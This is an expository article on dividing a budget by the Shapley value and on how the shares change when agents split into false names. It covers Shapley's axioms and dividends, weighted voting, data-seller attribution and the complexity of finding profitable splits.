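# Dividing a fixed budget by marginal contribution when the number of agents is unclear

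## How is a fixed budget divided by marginal contribution?

Cooperative game theory is the branch of game theory that assumes a group can act together and studies how its members should share what they produce. One family of rules divides the total by marginal contribution, so a member's share depends on how much more the group can produce with that member than without. The best-known rule in this family is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Economists and political scientists have applied it to shared costs and voting power, and machine-learning researchers use it to score the inputs of a model. The rule starts from a list of members, which people can dispute in practice. A firm and its subsidiary might count as one party or two, a person might enroll twice under different names, and some contributors join after the first payments have gone out. How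 much such changes affect the shares depends on how the rule calculates them.

### Agents, coalitions and value

An agent is one party that can receive a share (many authors write "player"). A coalition is any subset of the agents, including a single agent or all of them. The value function $v$ gives the amount each coalition could produce by itself, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, builds the theory on a finite set of agents $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a function of this kind. This description deliberately leaves out who does what and when. It treats value as something like money, which agents can transfer to each other at a one-to-one rate. It also assumes that agents outside a coalition cannot stop it from reaching its value, a strong assumption for, say, rival firms in one market.

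*Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) gives a game small enough to check by hand. None of its three agents, A, B and C, can produce anything alone. A and B together produce 7, A and C produce 6, B and C produce 5, and all three produce 10, which is the budget.

An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the coalition's value rises when the agent joins. A's marginal contribution is 0 when it joins nobody, 7 when it joins B, 6 when it joins C, and 5 when it joins B and C together. Anyone who wants to pay A for what it adds therefore has to decide how much weight to give each of these four numbers.

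Economists have long liked the principle of paying each agent the amount the group would lose if that agent left. In the example, A would get 5, B would get 4 and C would get 3, for a total of 12 against a budget of 10. Hart (1990) points out in *Advances in Value Theory* that a straightforward application of the principle does not make the payments add up to the budget.

The mismatch between marginal contributions and the budget can be much worse. In a unanimity game, the agents produce a fixed value only if every one of them takes part. If two agents play such a game for 100, removing either one leaves nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of 100 and the total is 200. With ten agents, the total would be 1,000. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, use a game of this type to show why "pay everyone their marginal contribution" is not a complete rule.

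The claims can also add up to less than the budget. Suppose either of two agents could produce the 100 alone, and together they still produce 100. Removing either agent leaves the total unchanged, so both claims are zero and none of the 100 is allocated. Scaling the claims to fit the budget would fix the three-agent example (giving 4.17, 3.33 and 2.50), but it can't help when every claim is zero. Scaling also ignores what coalitions produce when more than one agent is missing. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) compares this kind of counterfactual credit with the Shapley value and prefers the Shapley value, partly because its shares always add up to the total.

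### Averaging over joining orders

Suppose instead that the agents join one at a time, and each is paid the increase in value when it joins. If the order is A, B, C, the payments are $v(A) - v(\emptyset)$, then $v(AB) - v(A)$, then $v(ABC) - v(AB)$. With $v(\emptyset) = 0$, their sum simplifies to $v(ABC)$, which is the budget. This holds for any order and any value function.

But the payments depend heavily on the order in which the agents join. In the order A, B, C, the payments are 0, 7 and 3. In the reverse order, C gets 0 and A and B get 5 each. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* describe people who band together to get a bulk discount. The founders may bear a large setup cost, while those who join later enjoy the low price that the founders made possible. The value function contains no information about who joined first, and even a true order may be accidental.

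Shapley's answer is to average over all the orders, with equal weight on each. Three agents have six.

| Order of joining | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 23/6 ≈ 3.83 | 20/6 ≈ 3.33 | 17/6 ≈ 2.83 |

Each row sums to 10, so the averages also sum to 10. In the unanimity game for 100, the agent who comes last gets all 100. Each agent is last half the time, so each gets 50 on average. If either agent alone is enough to earn the 100, the agent who comes first gets all of it, and the average is again 50 each.

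With many agents it is wasteful to list orders, because an agent's marginal contribution depends only on which agents are already in the room, and not on how they lined up. If the set $S$ is in the room when agent $i$ enters, its members could have arrived in $|S|!$ ways, and the agents still outside can follow in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways. Collecting the orders by $S$ gives the usual formula for the Shapley value:

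$$\varphi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] \cdot |S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ without $i$, including the empty one. With three agents, the weights (the factorials divided by $n!$) are 1/3 for A joining an empty room, 1/6 for joining each single agent and 1/3 for joining the pair. This gives A $(0 + 7/2 + 6/2 + 5)/3 = 23/6$, as before. With ten agents there are 3,628,800 orders, but only 512 marginal contributions per agent.

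Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the number as an agent's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. There is more than one way to draw a random coalition, and Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, describes the lottery that fits the formula. It draws a size between 1 and $n$, with all sizes equally likely, then draws a coalition of that size from those that contain the agent, and pays the agent what it adds to the rest. Very small and very large coalitions therefore get more weight than they would if all coalitions were equally likely. The weights determine whether the payments add up to the budget. Under the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition of the other agents equal weight, the payments in the example would total 12.

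The Shapley value takes a simple form in a second example, where each agent owns some matter and the value of a coalition is the square of its total mass. Black holes are a physical model for this. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so owners who throw their matter into one hole can get rid of more entropy than owners who each make their own. If A owns 3 units and B owns 2, they are worth 9 and 4 alone and 25 together. If A comes first, A gets 9 and B gets 16. If B comes first, B gets 4 and A gets 21. The Shapley values are the averages, 15 for A and 10 for B.

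With any number of agents, call the total mass $M$. An agent with mass $m_i$ who joins a group of mass $x$ adds $(x + m_i)^2 - x^2 = m_i^2 + 2 m_i x$. Every other agent is ahead of $i$ in exactly half of the orders, so on average $x$ is half of the others' mass, or $(M - m_i)/2$. Substituting this gives

$$\varphi_i = m_i^2 + m_i(M - m_i) = m_i M$$

So each agent receives its own mass times the total mass, which is 3 × 5 and 2 × 5 in the case above. Proportional division, which divides the budget by mass alone, gives the same shares here, but the two methods give different shares for most other value functions.

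### Dividends

In 1959, John Harsanyi introduced another way to do the same calculation, which makes most questions about changing the list of agents much easier to answer. It splits the value function into pieces, called dividends, and assigns each one to the coalition responsible for it. A coalition's dividend is the value it creates beyond what the smaller coalitions within it already create.

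In *The Shapley Value, or How to Split a Bill*, Venkatesh describes two friends who would spend 20 and 25 dollars dining alone but 55 together, because each spends more freely in the other's company. Their individual dividends are 20 and 25, and the pair's dividend is the remaining 10. Venkatesh averages each friend's marginal contribution over the two orders in which they could join the meal. This gives shares of 25 and 30, which equal each person's solo bill plus half of the 10.

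In general the definition is recursive. Start with $d(\{i\}) = v(\{i\})$ for single agents and work upward:

$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{S \subsetneq T} d(S)$$

where the sum runs over the smaller nonempty coalitions inside $T$. The value of any coalition is then the sum of all the dividends inside it. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

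This agrees with the average over orders because, when agents enter one at a time, the last member of $T$ to enter receives the whole dividend $d(T)$. Each member of $T$ is last equally often across all orders, so each receives $d(T)/|T|$ on average.

Dividends can be negative, as the three-agent example shows. The pairs have dividends of 7, 6 and 5, which add to 18, but the three agents together produce only 10, so the trio's dividend is 10 − 18 = −8. It is negative because the pairs' gains overlap and the group cannot collect all of them. A gets half of 7, half of 6 and a third of −8, which is 3.5 + 3 − 2.67 = 3.83, as in the table.

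In the squared-mass example, expanding the square gives a dividend of $m_i^2$ for each agent and $2 m_i m_j$ for each pair. Coalitions of three or more have no dividend. Agent $i$ receives $m_i^2$ plus $m_i m_j$ from each pair it belongs to, which again adds up to $m_i M$, without the need to count orders.

Using dividends can take much less work than averaging over joining orders. *Fair Economic Division*, a paper on sharing the proceeds of joint work, gives an example with four people. Persons 1, 2 and 3 write one program, and persons 1, 2 and 4 write a related one. Each program is worth $1 million alone, but a buyer will pay $2.5 million for both. No other group has anything to sell. There are 24 joining orders but only three nonzero dividends, which are $1 million for each trio and $0.5 million for all four people together. Each dividend is split equally among the members of its group,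 so persons 1 and 2 each get 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/8, or about $0.79 million, and persons 3 and 4 each get 1/3 + 1/8, or about $0.46 million.

### The axioms

Splitting dividends equally, or weighting all orders equally, needs a justification. Shapley listed conditions that a fair rule should meet and proved that only one rule meets them, rather than starting from either procedure.

- Budget balance: the shares add up to $v(N)$. (Economists call this efficiency.)
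- Symmetry: if two agents add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive the same share.
- Null agent: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the same agents face two games $v$ and $w$, each agent's share in the combined game $v + w$ is the sum of its shares in the two.

Shapley's original version, set out in Narahari's *The Shapley Value* (2012), had three conditions because one of them covered both budget balance and the null-agent condition. That condition required any set of agents that includes everyone who makes a difference to divide the whole value among its members.

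The uniqueness proof uses unanimity games, for which three of the axioms determine every agent's share. In the unanimity game for a coalition $T$, any coalition that includes all of $T$ produces an amount $\alpha$, and every other coalition produces zero. Agents outside $T$ never add anything, so they get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. The shares must add up to $\alpha$, so each member gets $\alpha/|T|$.

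Every value function is a sum of such games in exactly one way, and the amounts in those games are the dividends. The example is the sum of 7 for the pair AB, 6 for AC, 5 for BC, and −8 for all three. By additivity, each agent's share in the whole game is the sum of its shares in the pieces, which is the dividend formula. So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and it is easy to check from the formulas above that the Shapley value does.

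The proof in *Fair Economic Division* doesn't need games of negative value, because it moves negative terms like the "minus 8" to the other side of the equation. The original game plus a unanimity game worth 8 to the trio equals the sum of the three pair games, and additivity applies to both sides.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms can single out the Shapley value without being imposed on every conceivable game on the same agents. It is enough to impose them on games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game at hand, where a subgame is what remains when only some of the agents are available. This matters because two people with one project to divide might not care what a rule would do in every conceivable game, and might refuse to be bound by a principle that covers all of them.

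Suppose three people write one program together, the unfinished program is worth nothing, and person 1 works twice as fast as the other two. The value function treats all three alike, so by symmetry each gets a third of the million dollars. *Fair Economic Division* calls this unfair and proposes to split each dividend in proportion to productivity, which gives 500,000, 250,000 and 250,000 dollars. The value function seems to leave out something the critic cares about, which doesn't make symmetry wrong. Where a faster worker makes smaller groups more valuable, the ordinary Shapley value already reflects it. Weights can account for what $v$ leaves out, and Shapley considered them in 1953. But Dehez credits Guillermo Owen with noticing that a higher weight can lower an agent's share, because the agent also takes a larger part of the negative dividends.

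### The doubt about additivity

Additivity is the most questioned of the four axioms. Serrano thinks it has the least normative content and is mainly a mathematical convenience. Endriss finds the other three convincing but expects disagreement about additivity.

Additivity excludes the rule that splits the budget equally among all agents except the null ones. That rule balances the budget, treats interchangeable agents alike and gives nothing to an agent that adds nothing. In the three-agent example it pays each agent 3.33, and it would still do so if A were responsible for nearly all of the value, as long as B and C each added something to at least one group. Additivity requires each agent's total payment to be the same whether projects are settled separately or together, and the equal split fails this test. Suppose one project worth 7 needs A and B, and another worth 5 needs B and C. The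 rule pays A 3.5, B 6 and C 2.5 if the projects are settled separately, but 4 each if they are settled together.

Additivity is natural in some settings. If $v$ and $w$ describe two services with separate costs, each agent's share of the joint bill should presumably be the sum of its shares of the separate bills. Additivity is also natural under uncertainty. Narahari imagines a cricket team whose prospects depend on the coin toss, and requires that a player's expected share before the toss equal the average of what the player would get after winning it and after losing it. The case for additivity is weaker when the two games affect each other. The notes *The Shapley value* point out that the combined game may induce behavior unrelated to what either game would induce alone, and then it is not clear why the shares should add.

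One reply is to drop the axiom. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that additivity and the null-agent condition can both be replaced with marginality, which requires an agent's share to depend only on its own marginal contributions. If agent A adds the same amounts to the same coalitions in two games, A gets the same share in both, however else the games differ. The Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies budget balance, symmetry and marginality.

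Surprisingly, additivity follows from this, even though marginality doesn't involve sums of games. One proof uses induction on the number of coalitions with a nonzero dividend. If there are none, every agent gets zero by symmetry and budget balance. Otherwise, consider an agent missing from at least one of these coalitions. Deleting the dividends of all the coalitions it is missing from doesn't change its marginal contributions, so its share stays the same. The resulting game has fewer nonzero dividends, so the induction hypothesis already determines that share. Any remaining agents belong to every coalition with a nonzero dividend, so they are interchangeable and split the rest of the budget equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

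Young gives a much better argument than Shapley for someone who already wants to pay by marginal contribution and dislikes additivity only as a technicality. His argument is less persuasive to someone who doubts marginal contribution itself, because he assumes it. Serrano remarks that Shapley's axioms, except possibly the null-agent condition, hardly hint at marginal contributions, which makes Shapley's theorem the more surprising of the two.

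The economist Roger Myerson takes a different route. Myerson, in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, starts from the idea that when people cooperate, they should gain equally from it. From this he arrives at balanced contributions: what agent $i$ would lose if $j$ left equals what $j$ would lose if $i$ left. In symbols, with $\varphi_i(N)$ for agent $i$'s share when the agents in $N$ take part,

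$$\varphi_i(N) - \varphi_i(N \setminus \{j\}) = \varphi_j(N) - \varphi_j(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Balanced contributions and budget balance for every subset of the agents together determine all the shares. With two agents, each gets its solo value plus half of the pair's dividend. So in the three-agent example, A and B would get 3.5 each without C, A and C would get 3 each without B, and B and C would get 2.5 each without A. Balanced contributions between A and B then require A's share to exceed B's by 0.5, and between A and C they require A's share to exceed C's by 1. The shares add up to 10, so A gets 3.83, B gets 3.33 and C gets 2.83. This derivation uses neither additivity nor symmetry.

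The balance condition requires two agents to affect each other's shares equally, even if the effect is harmful. B's share would rise from 3.33 to 3.5 if C left, and C's would rise from 2.83 to 3 if B left. Each lowers the other's share by 0.17 because they compete to partner with A.

Myerson admits that equal gains require comparing one person's benefit with another's, which is hard to justify for utility in general. When the shares are money from one budget, the comparison is at least well defined, although a dollar may still not mean the same to everyone.

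Paying each agent what would be lost without it, the original idea, can also work if the loss is measured with a different function. *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, replaces the value function with a function $P$, the potential, chosen so that the losses add up to the budget in every game. Only one such function is zero when there are no agents, and the losses it produces are the Shapley shares. For the unanimity game worth 100, the potential is 50, so removing either agent loses 50 instead of 100. In the three-agent example, the potential is 3.5, 3 and 2.5 for the pairs and 19/3 for the whole group. Removing A takes it from 6.33 to 2.5, a loss of 3.83. This calculation uses only the game and its subgames, so here too nobody has to agree on principles for unrelated games.

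### A budget produced and a budget set beforehand

So far the budget has been $v(N)$, the amount that the whole group produces. People also use marginal contribution to divide a sum that someone fixed in advance, such as a prize pool, a grant or a bonus fund. Then $v$ is only a score. It might measure the accuracy of a forecast or the number of bugs found, and its units need have nothing to do with money. The natural procedure is to compute the Shapley value of each agent's contribution to the score and scale the results to fit the budget $B$:

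$$\text{share of } i = B \cdot \frac{\varphi_i(v)}{v(N)}$$

Scaling to the budget requires a positive total score. Scaling the scores first gives the same result as scaling the shares afterward because, as Dehez notes, multiplying a game by a positive constant multiplies every Shapley share by the same constant. With masses 3 and 2 and a budget of 100, A gets 60 and B gets 40.

The effect of a newcomer depends on the kind of budget. Suppose C arrives with mass 1. If the group divides what it produces, the total rises from 25 to 36 and the shares become 18, 12 and 6, so A and B both gain from C's arrival. If the group divides a preset 100, the shares become 50, 33.3 and 16.7. C contributes as much as in the first case, but every unit C receives comes from A or B.

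Scaling also removes some of the justification for the rule. Suppose A's and B's work each score 10, with no interaction between them, and they split 100 evenly. If B's score then rises to 30, A still adds 10 to every coalition, but its payment falls from 50 to 25, which violates marginality. Additivity also fails, because adding two games together does not increase the budget. Budget balance, symmetry and the null-agent condition still hold. The uniqueness theorems therefore support using the Shapley value to compute the scores, but paying in proportion to those scores needs a separate justification.

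For both kinds of budget, every axiom is stated for a given list of agents. Budget balance sums over the list, symmetry compares two agents on it, and additivity and marginality compare two games with the same list. Balanced contributions and the potential compare lists of different lengths, but only by removing an agent along with everything it brings. The null-agent condition gives a little protection against a list that is too long, because an agent that adds nothing has no part in any dividend and leaves the other shares unchanged. But no axiom compares a game in which one agent holds a resource with a game in which two agents share that resource.

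## What happens to the shares when one agent is counted as two?

A factory has one owner and ten workers. Each worker produces one unit if the owner takes part and nothing otherwise, and the owner produces nothing alone. A worker therefore adds one unit by joining after the owner and nothing by joining before. These are equally likely when the agents join in random order, so each worker's share is 1/2 unit. That leaves 5 of the 10 units for the owner.

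Now suppose the factory has two owners, each holding one of the two keys needed to open the doors. The machines, workers and output are the same as before. A worker now adds a unit only by joining after both owners, which happens in a third of the joining orders. Each worker therefore gets 1/3, and the owners get 6.67 between them. With $k$ owners and $k$ keys, a worker joins after all the owners with probability $1/(k+1)$, which leaves the owners with $10k/(k+1)$.

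| Owners | Each owner receives | Owners together | Each worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |

The owners' total rises from 5 to 6.67. The owner who joins first adds nothing, and the later one gets a unit for each worker already there. The later of two owners tends to join later than a sole owner would, so on average 6.67 workers are already there instead of 5.

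If the owners are two people who decide separately, the workers have to satisfy both, and there is at least an argument for giving ownership a larger share. That argument doesn't apply if one person has put the second key in the name of a shell company. But the value function is the same in both cases, so the Shapley value assigns the same shares.

### The general rule

Dividends show when a split changes the shares and by how much. A split replaces agent $i$ with two agents, $i'$ and $i''$, that together hold just what $i$ held. A coalition with both halves is worth what it was worth with $i$, and a coalition with neither keeps its old value. The new game also needs a value for every coalition with only one half. The old value function doesn't contain these values, which depend on what each half can do without the other. In the factory, neither half can do anything without the other.

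Let $T$ be any set of other agents, and write $d$ for dividends before the split and $d'$ for dividends after it. The two halves together must add to every group of others what $i$ added to it. Applying this to the empty group, then to single agents, then to pairs and so on gives

$$d(T \cup \{i\}) = d'(T \cup \{i'\}) + d'(T \cup \{i''\}) + d'(T \cup \{i', i''\})$$

So the split breaks each of $i$'s old dividends into three parts. A coalition with only one half has as many members as the old coalition had, and that half gets the same fraction of the dividend that $i$ used to get. Nothing changes there. But a coalition with both halves has one member more than before. If it has $s$ members, the halves get $2/s$ of its dividend, where $i$ got $1/(s-1)$ of the same amount. The difference is

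$$\frac{2}{s} - \frac{1}{s-1} = \frac{s-2}{s(s-1)}$$

and the change in the agent's total is the sum over all coalitions $S$ that contain both halves:

$$\Delta = \sum_{S \ni i', i''} \frac{s-2}{s(s-1)}\, d'(S)$$

The agent's gain comes from the other $s-2$ members of each coalition, whose fractions fall from $1/(s-1)$ to $1/s$. The gain is 1/6 of the dividend in coalitions of three or four, 3/20 in coalitions of five, and less in larger ones. In the factory, each of the ten workers forms a coalition of three with the two owners, and each coalition has a dividend of 1. The owners' combined share therefore rises by 10/6, from 5 to 6.67.

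For $s = 2$ the change is zero, because the coalition contains only the two halves and no other agent's share can fall. A dividend between one half and one other agent also causes no change, since they split it evenly, just as $i$ and that agent did. A split therefore leaves the shares unchanged if every synergy in the new game is between two agents.

The squared-mass game from the previous section is of this type. A has mass 3, B has mass 2, and A's share is 15. If A splits into masses of 2 and 1, the two parts get 2 × 5 and 1 × 5, which still total 15. If a coalition is instead worth the cube of its mass, coalitions of three have dividends too, and splitting increases an agent's total share. Suppose A has mass 2 and B has mass 1. They are worth 8 and 1 alone and 27 together, so A gets 17 and B gets 10. If A splits into two units of mass 1, each of the three identical agents gets 9, so A's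 total rises to 18.

It isn't enough for the synergies to be pairwise before the split. In the factory with one owner, every dividend belongs to a pair made up of the owner and one worker. Dividing the keys between two owners turns each pair into a coalition of three. If the owners divide the machines instead, and each worker makes half a unit on each owner's machines, all dividends are still pairwise and the owners get 2.5 each, or 5 together.

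### When splitting pays and when it costs

Dividends can be negative, so a split can also lower an agent's total. Two small games show both directions.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider people who sell training data and can divide one dataset between several accounts. In their example, A's data and B's data form a unanimity game worth 1, so each seller gets 1/2. A then divides its data between two accounts in such a way that all three parts are necessary. Each account gets 1/3 and A's total rises to 2/3, since A now has two chances out of three to arrive last and collect everything. Burnat and Davidson think that such complements are natural in machine learning, for instance when the two accounts hold the two halves of a translation pair. (Copying, where A enters the same data twice, is a different manipulation, because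 either copy can then stand in for the other.)

In the other game, either agent alone is enough to earn the 1, so each gets 1/2 again. Suppose A then splits into two halves that are both needed to replace B. B contributes the 1 unless both halves of A arrive before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so B's share rises to 2/3 and A's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A loses 1/6 because the full coalition's dividend of −1 is now divided equally among three agents instead of two, and A's halves together take 2/3 of it where A took 1/2.

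What matters is how the other agents affect the halves' need for each other. Call the amount that the halves produce together, beyond what they would add separately, their synergy. In the training-data game the halves have no synergy without B and a synergy of 1 with B. In the game where B alone is enough, they have a synergy of 1 without B and none with B. To state this for any game, let each of the other agents be present with probability $t$, independently, and let $\sigma(t)$ be the expected synergy of the halves. Then

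$$\Delta = \int_0^1 (2t - 1)\,\sigma(t)\,dt$$

This is the dividend formula in another form. A dividend that the halves share with $r$ others is available with probability $t^r$, and the integral of $(2t-1)t^r$ is $2/(r+2) - 1/(r+1)$, the same fraction as before. Synergy reduces the gain from splitting when fewer than half of the others are present on average, and increases it when more than half are. If the synergy is the same whoever else is present, these two effects cancel. If it grows as others join, splitting raises the agent's total share, and if it shrinks, splitting lowers it. Merging two agents is the reverse of splitting, so the signs flip. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, found that a third difference of the value function determines whether merging is profitable. This difference measures how the synergy between two agents changes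 when another agent joins.

In a unanimity game nothing limits the gain to two names. If one of $n$ necessary agents splits into $k$ parts that are all necessary, there are $n+k-1$ equal shares and the agent holds $k$ of them. As Burnat and Davidson show, its total grows by a factor of

$$\frac{k/(n+k-1)}{1/n} = \frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

With two agents and two names, the factor is 4/3. With ten agents and two names, it is 20/11, so the agent's share of a budget of 100 rises from 10 to 18.2. As $k$ grows, the share approaches the whole budget, but each new name adds less than the one before. For two agents and a budget of 100, A gets 50 with one name, 66.7 with two, 75 with three and 80 with four. If each extra name costs A 6, it should stop at three. If B does the same, each gets 50 again but has spent 12 on extra names.

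### False names in weighted voting

Researchers have worked out the effects of splitting in most detail for weighted voting. Each agent has a weight, and a coalition is worth 1 if its total weight reaches a quota and 0 if it doesn't. The weights might be parties' seats, or the money and time that agents put into a task. An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of joining orders in which its arrival makes the total weight reach the quota. Political scientists call this the Shapley–Shubik index and use it to measure voting power. A party splits its weight if it breaks up before an election, and an anonymous user does so by opening a second account.

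*Divide and Conquer* (Bachrach and Elkind, 2008) gives an example with weights 8, 8, 1 and 2 and a quota of 11. The agent with weight 2 is pivotal only when it joins third, after one of the 8s and the 1. That happens in 4 of 24 orders, so its share is 1/6. If it splits into two agents with weight 1 each, each is pivotal in 12 of 120 orders, so their combined share is 24/120, or 1/5.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose the agent, before it is split, is pivotal in position $k$ of some order of $n$ agents. After the split there are $n+1$ times as many orders, so each new order counts for $1/(n+1)$ as much as an old one. The number of new orders in which one of the agent's halves is pivotal depends on what the halves can do at that point.

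- If it takes both halves to reach the quota, the later half has to stand where the whole agent stood, and the earlier half can stand anywhere before it. Either half can be the earlier one, so there are $2k$ such orders.
- If either half would be enough, the earlier half has to stand there and the later half can stand anywhere after it. This gives $2(n+1-k)$ orders.
- If one half would be enough and the other wouldn't, the sufficient half is pivotal wherever the other one stands. This gives $n+1$ orders, so the share doesn't change.

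In the example, $n$ is 4, $k$ is 3 and both halves are necessary, so the agent gets 6 new orders, one more than the 5 that would have kept its share the same. An agent whose halves are both necessary gains if it tends to be pivotal late and loses if early.

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, show how much the effect of splitting depends on the quota. If three agents of weight 2 each have a share of 1/3, and one splits into two agents of weight 1, four new orders are necessary to keep its share the same.

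| Quota | Pivotal position before the split | What it takes to reach the quota there | New orders | Share after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | both halves | 6 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3 | either half | 2 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 2 | both halves | 4 | 1/3 |

The original game is the same whether the quota is 6 or 5, because all three agents together reach the quota and no two of them do. Yet splitting the agent raises its share by half when the quota is 6 and cuts it in half when the quota is 5. So nobody can tell from the value function on the original list whether a split will increase the agent's share. Here the weights and the quota provide the missing information, but many other games have nothing comparable.

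The count of orders also limits how much an agent can gain or lose. Since $k$ lies between 1 and $n$, each old order turns into at least 2 and at most $2n$ new ones. The total after a split in two is therefore at least $2/(n+1)$ and at most $2n/(n+1)$ times the old share. Bachrach and Elkind proved both bounds and showed that an agent can reach them. If $n$ agents have weight 2 each, a quota of $2n$ gives the largest possible gain and a quota of $2n-1$ gives the largest possible loss. With ten agents, the same split turns a share of 10% into 18.2% if the quota is 20 and into 1.8% if it is 19. The possible loss grows with the number of agents, while the total after a split always stays below twice the old share.

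More than two names can do more damage. Let two agents have weight 5 each, with a quota of 6. Each gets 1/2. If one of them splits into $k$ parts with whole-number weights, the other agent needs just one of the parts, while the parts can't win without that agent. The other agent is then pivotal unless it comes first, and the splitter's total is only $1/(k+1)$. That is 1/3 with two names and 1/6 with five. (The published versions of this example give 2/3 for two names, which would require each half to be pivotal after the other half, and their combined weight of 5 is too small for that.)

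A different way of averaging marginal contributions can reverse the result. Aziz and colleagues also study the Banzhaf index, which scales the Banzhaf values so that they add up to 1. With weights 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a quota of 5, the large agent has a Shapley share of 2/5 and a Banzhaf index of 5/17, or about 0.29. If it splits into two agents of weight 1, all six agents are identical and its total is 1/3 under both rules, which is less than its original Shapley share but more than its original Banzhaf index.

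### How hard it is to find a profitable split

A split can backfire, so an agent would want to calculate its effect beforehand. Bachrach and Elkind proved that even deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof builds on the classic problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. They multiply each number by 8 and use the result as the weight of one large agent, then add two small agents with weights 1 and 2. The quota is half the total weight of the large agents, plus 3.

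If the numbers have no equal division, every group of large agents weighs at least 4 more or 4 less than half of the large agents' total weight. The two small agents weigh only 3 together, so they never make a difference, and the agent with weight 2 gets nothing whether it splits or not. If an equal division exists, that agent has some power and always gains by splitting into 1 and 1. Anyone who could tell whether the agent has a profitable split could therefore tell whether the numbers have an equal division.

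The problem is harder still. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that it is complete for the class PP when the number of names is fixed. PP covers questions about whether a majority of a huge set of cases has some property, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP. If they are right, there is no general way to verify quickly that a split is profitable. The problem is at least this hard when the agent may choose among splits into any given number of names.

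The hardness that Bachrach and Elkind saw as a barrier to manipulation is a weak barrier, because the proofs concern the worst case, with very large weights. If the weights are moderate, an agent can try every way to split its weight into two whole numbers and estimate the resulting shares by sampling joining orders. Aziz and colleagues did this for random games with 5 to 24 agents, weights around 200 and a random quota. For the Shapley value, they found at least one profitable split in more than 95.5% of the games in every setting they tried.

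In every setting, though, fewer than 40% of the possible splits in these games raised the agent's share, and in most settings more than 70% lowered it. An agent that splits at random will therefore usually lower its share, but one that knows the quota and everyone's weights can usually find a split that raises it. This is why Aziz and colleagues consider such attacks a real problem despite their own hardness results. Their simulations assume this knowledge and keep everyone else's weights fixed while one agent searches. They don't cover the harder problem of an agent that has to guess how others will split.

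### Moving credit around on a fixed list

The Shapley value looks much more robust if the list of agents stays the same. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, ask whether a group of agents can raise its total by changing which of its members get credit for what. The group may change the values of its own subgroups, as long as the value of the whole group and the amount that outsiders add to any part of the group stay the same.

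Under these conditions the group can't gain anything. Each outsider makes the same marginal contributions before and after the change, so its Shapley share stays the same. The budget is also unchanged, so the group's total must stay the same too.

Their example is a company that advertises through search, display and email. Email alone scores −10, because customers take it for spam. Email and display together score 1, email and search score 40, and all three score 54. Suppose the managers of email and search agree to credit email with 12 points of their joint success. Email alone now scores 2, and email with display scores 13. Display still adds 11 to email, so display's share and the combined share of email and search don't change.

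The result changes if the managers can also affect what display seems to add. Say they raise email's own score to 2 but leave the score of email and display together at 1. Display now appears to add −1 to email instead of 11. With three agents, this contribution has a weight of 1/6, so 2 points move from display to email and search. Basteck and Huettner show that a rule that also resists this stronger manipulation, treats interchangeable agents alike and balances the budget must divide the budget equally among all agents, except possibly when there are only two. Equal division gives every additional name a full share, so it is a poor defense against splitting.

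Immunity to the weaker manipulation can also replace additivity in Shapley's characterization. For any number of agents other than two, the Shapley value is the only rule that has this immunity, satisfies budget balance, symmetry and the null-agent condition, and never raises a group's total payment when only that group's value falls. For someone worried about manipulation of credit within a known group, this is a better reason to accept the rule than additivity.

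The factory example shows how easily an owner can get around this protection. If the sole owner registers a second name that holds nothing, the list grows to twelve agents, but the second name is a null agent and the owner still gets 5. Suppose the owner then gives the second name one of the two keys. A worker who joins the owner alone used to add a unit and now adds nothing, so the condition about outsiders fails. The owner's total across both names rises to 6.67, even though transferring the key doesn't change the list of agents.

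## Can any rule give the same shares however the agents are counted?

A rule is false-name-proof if no agent can raise its total payment by appearing under several names. Burnat and Davidson prove that no false-name-proof rule can pay every reported name its Shapley value. Their training-data example from the previous section is enough to prove this, because paying Shapley values before and after A splits raises A's total from 1/2 to 2/3. The conflict therefore arises even when every coalition is worth 0 or 1 and a new member never lowers a coalition's value.

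The theorem is about the Shapley value, but the proof uses only two properties of that rule. It pays out the whole budget, and it pays interchangeable agents equally. Any rule with these properties pays two necessary agents 1/2 of the budget each and three necessary agents 1/3 each. So if one of two necessary agents is split into two agents who are both necessary, their combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, whatever the rule does in other games.

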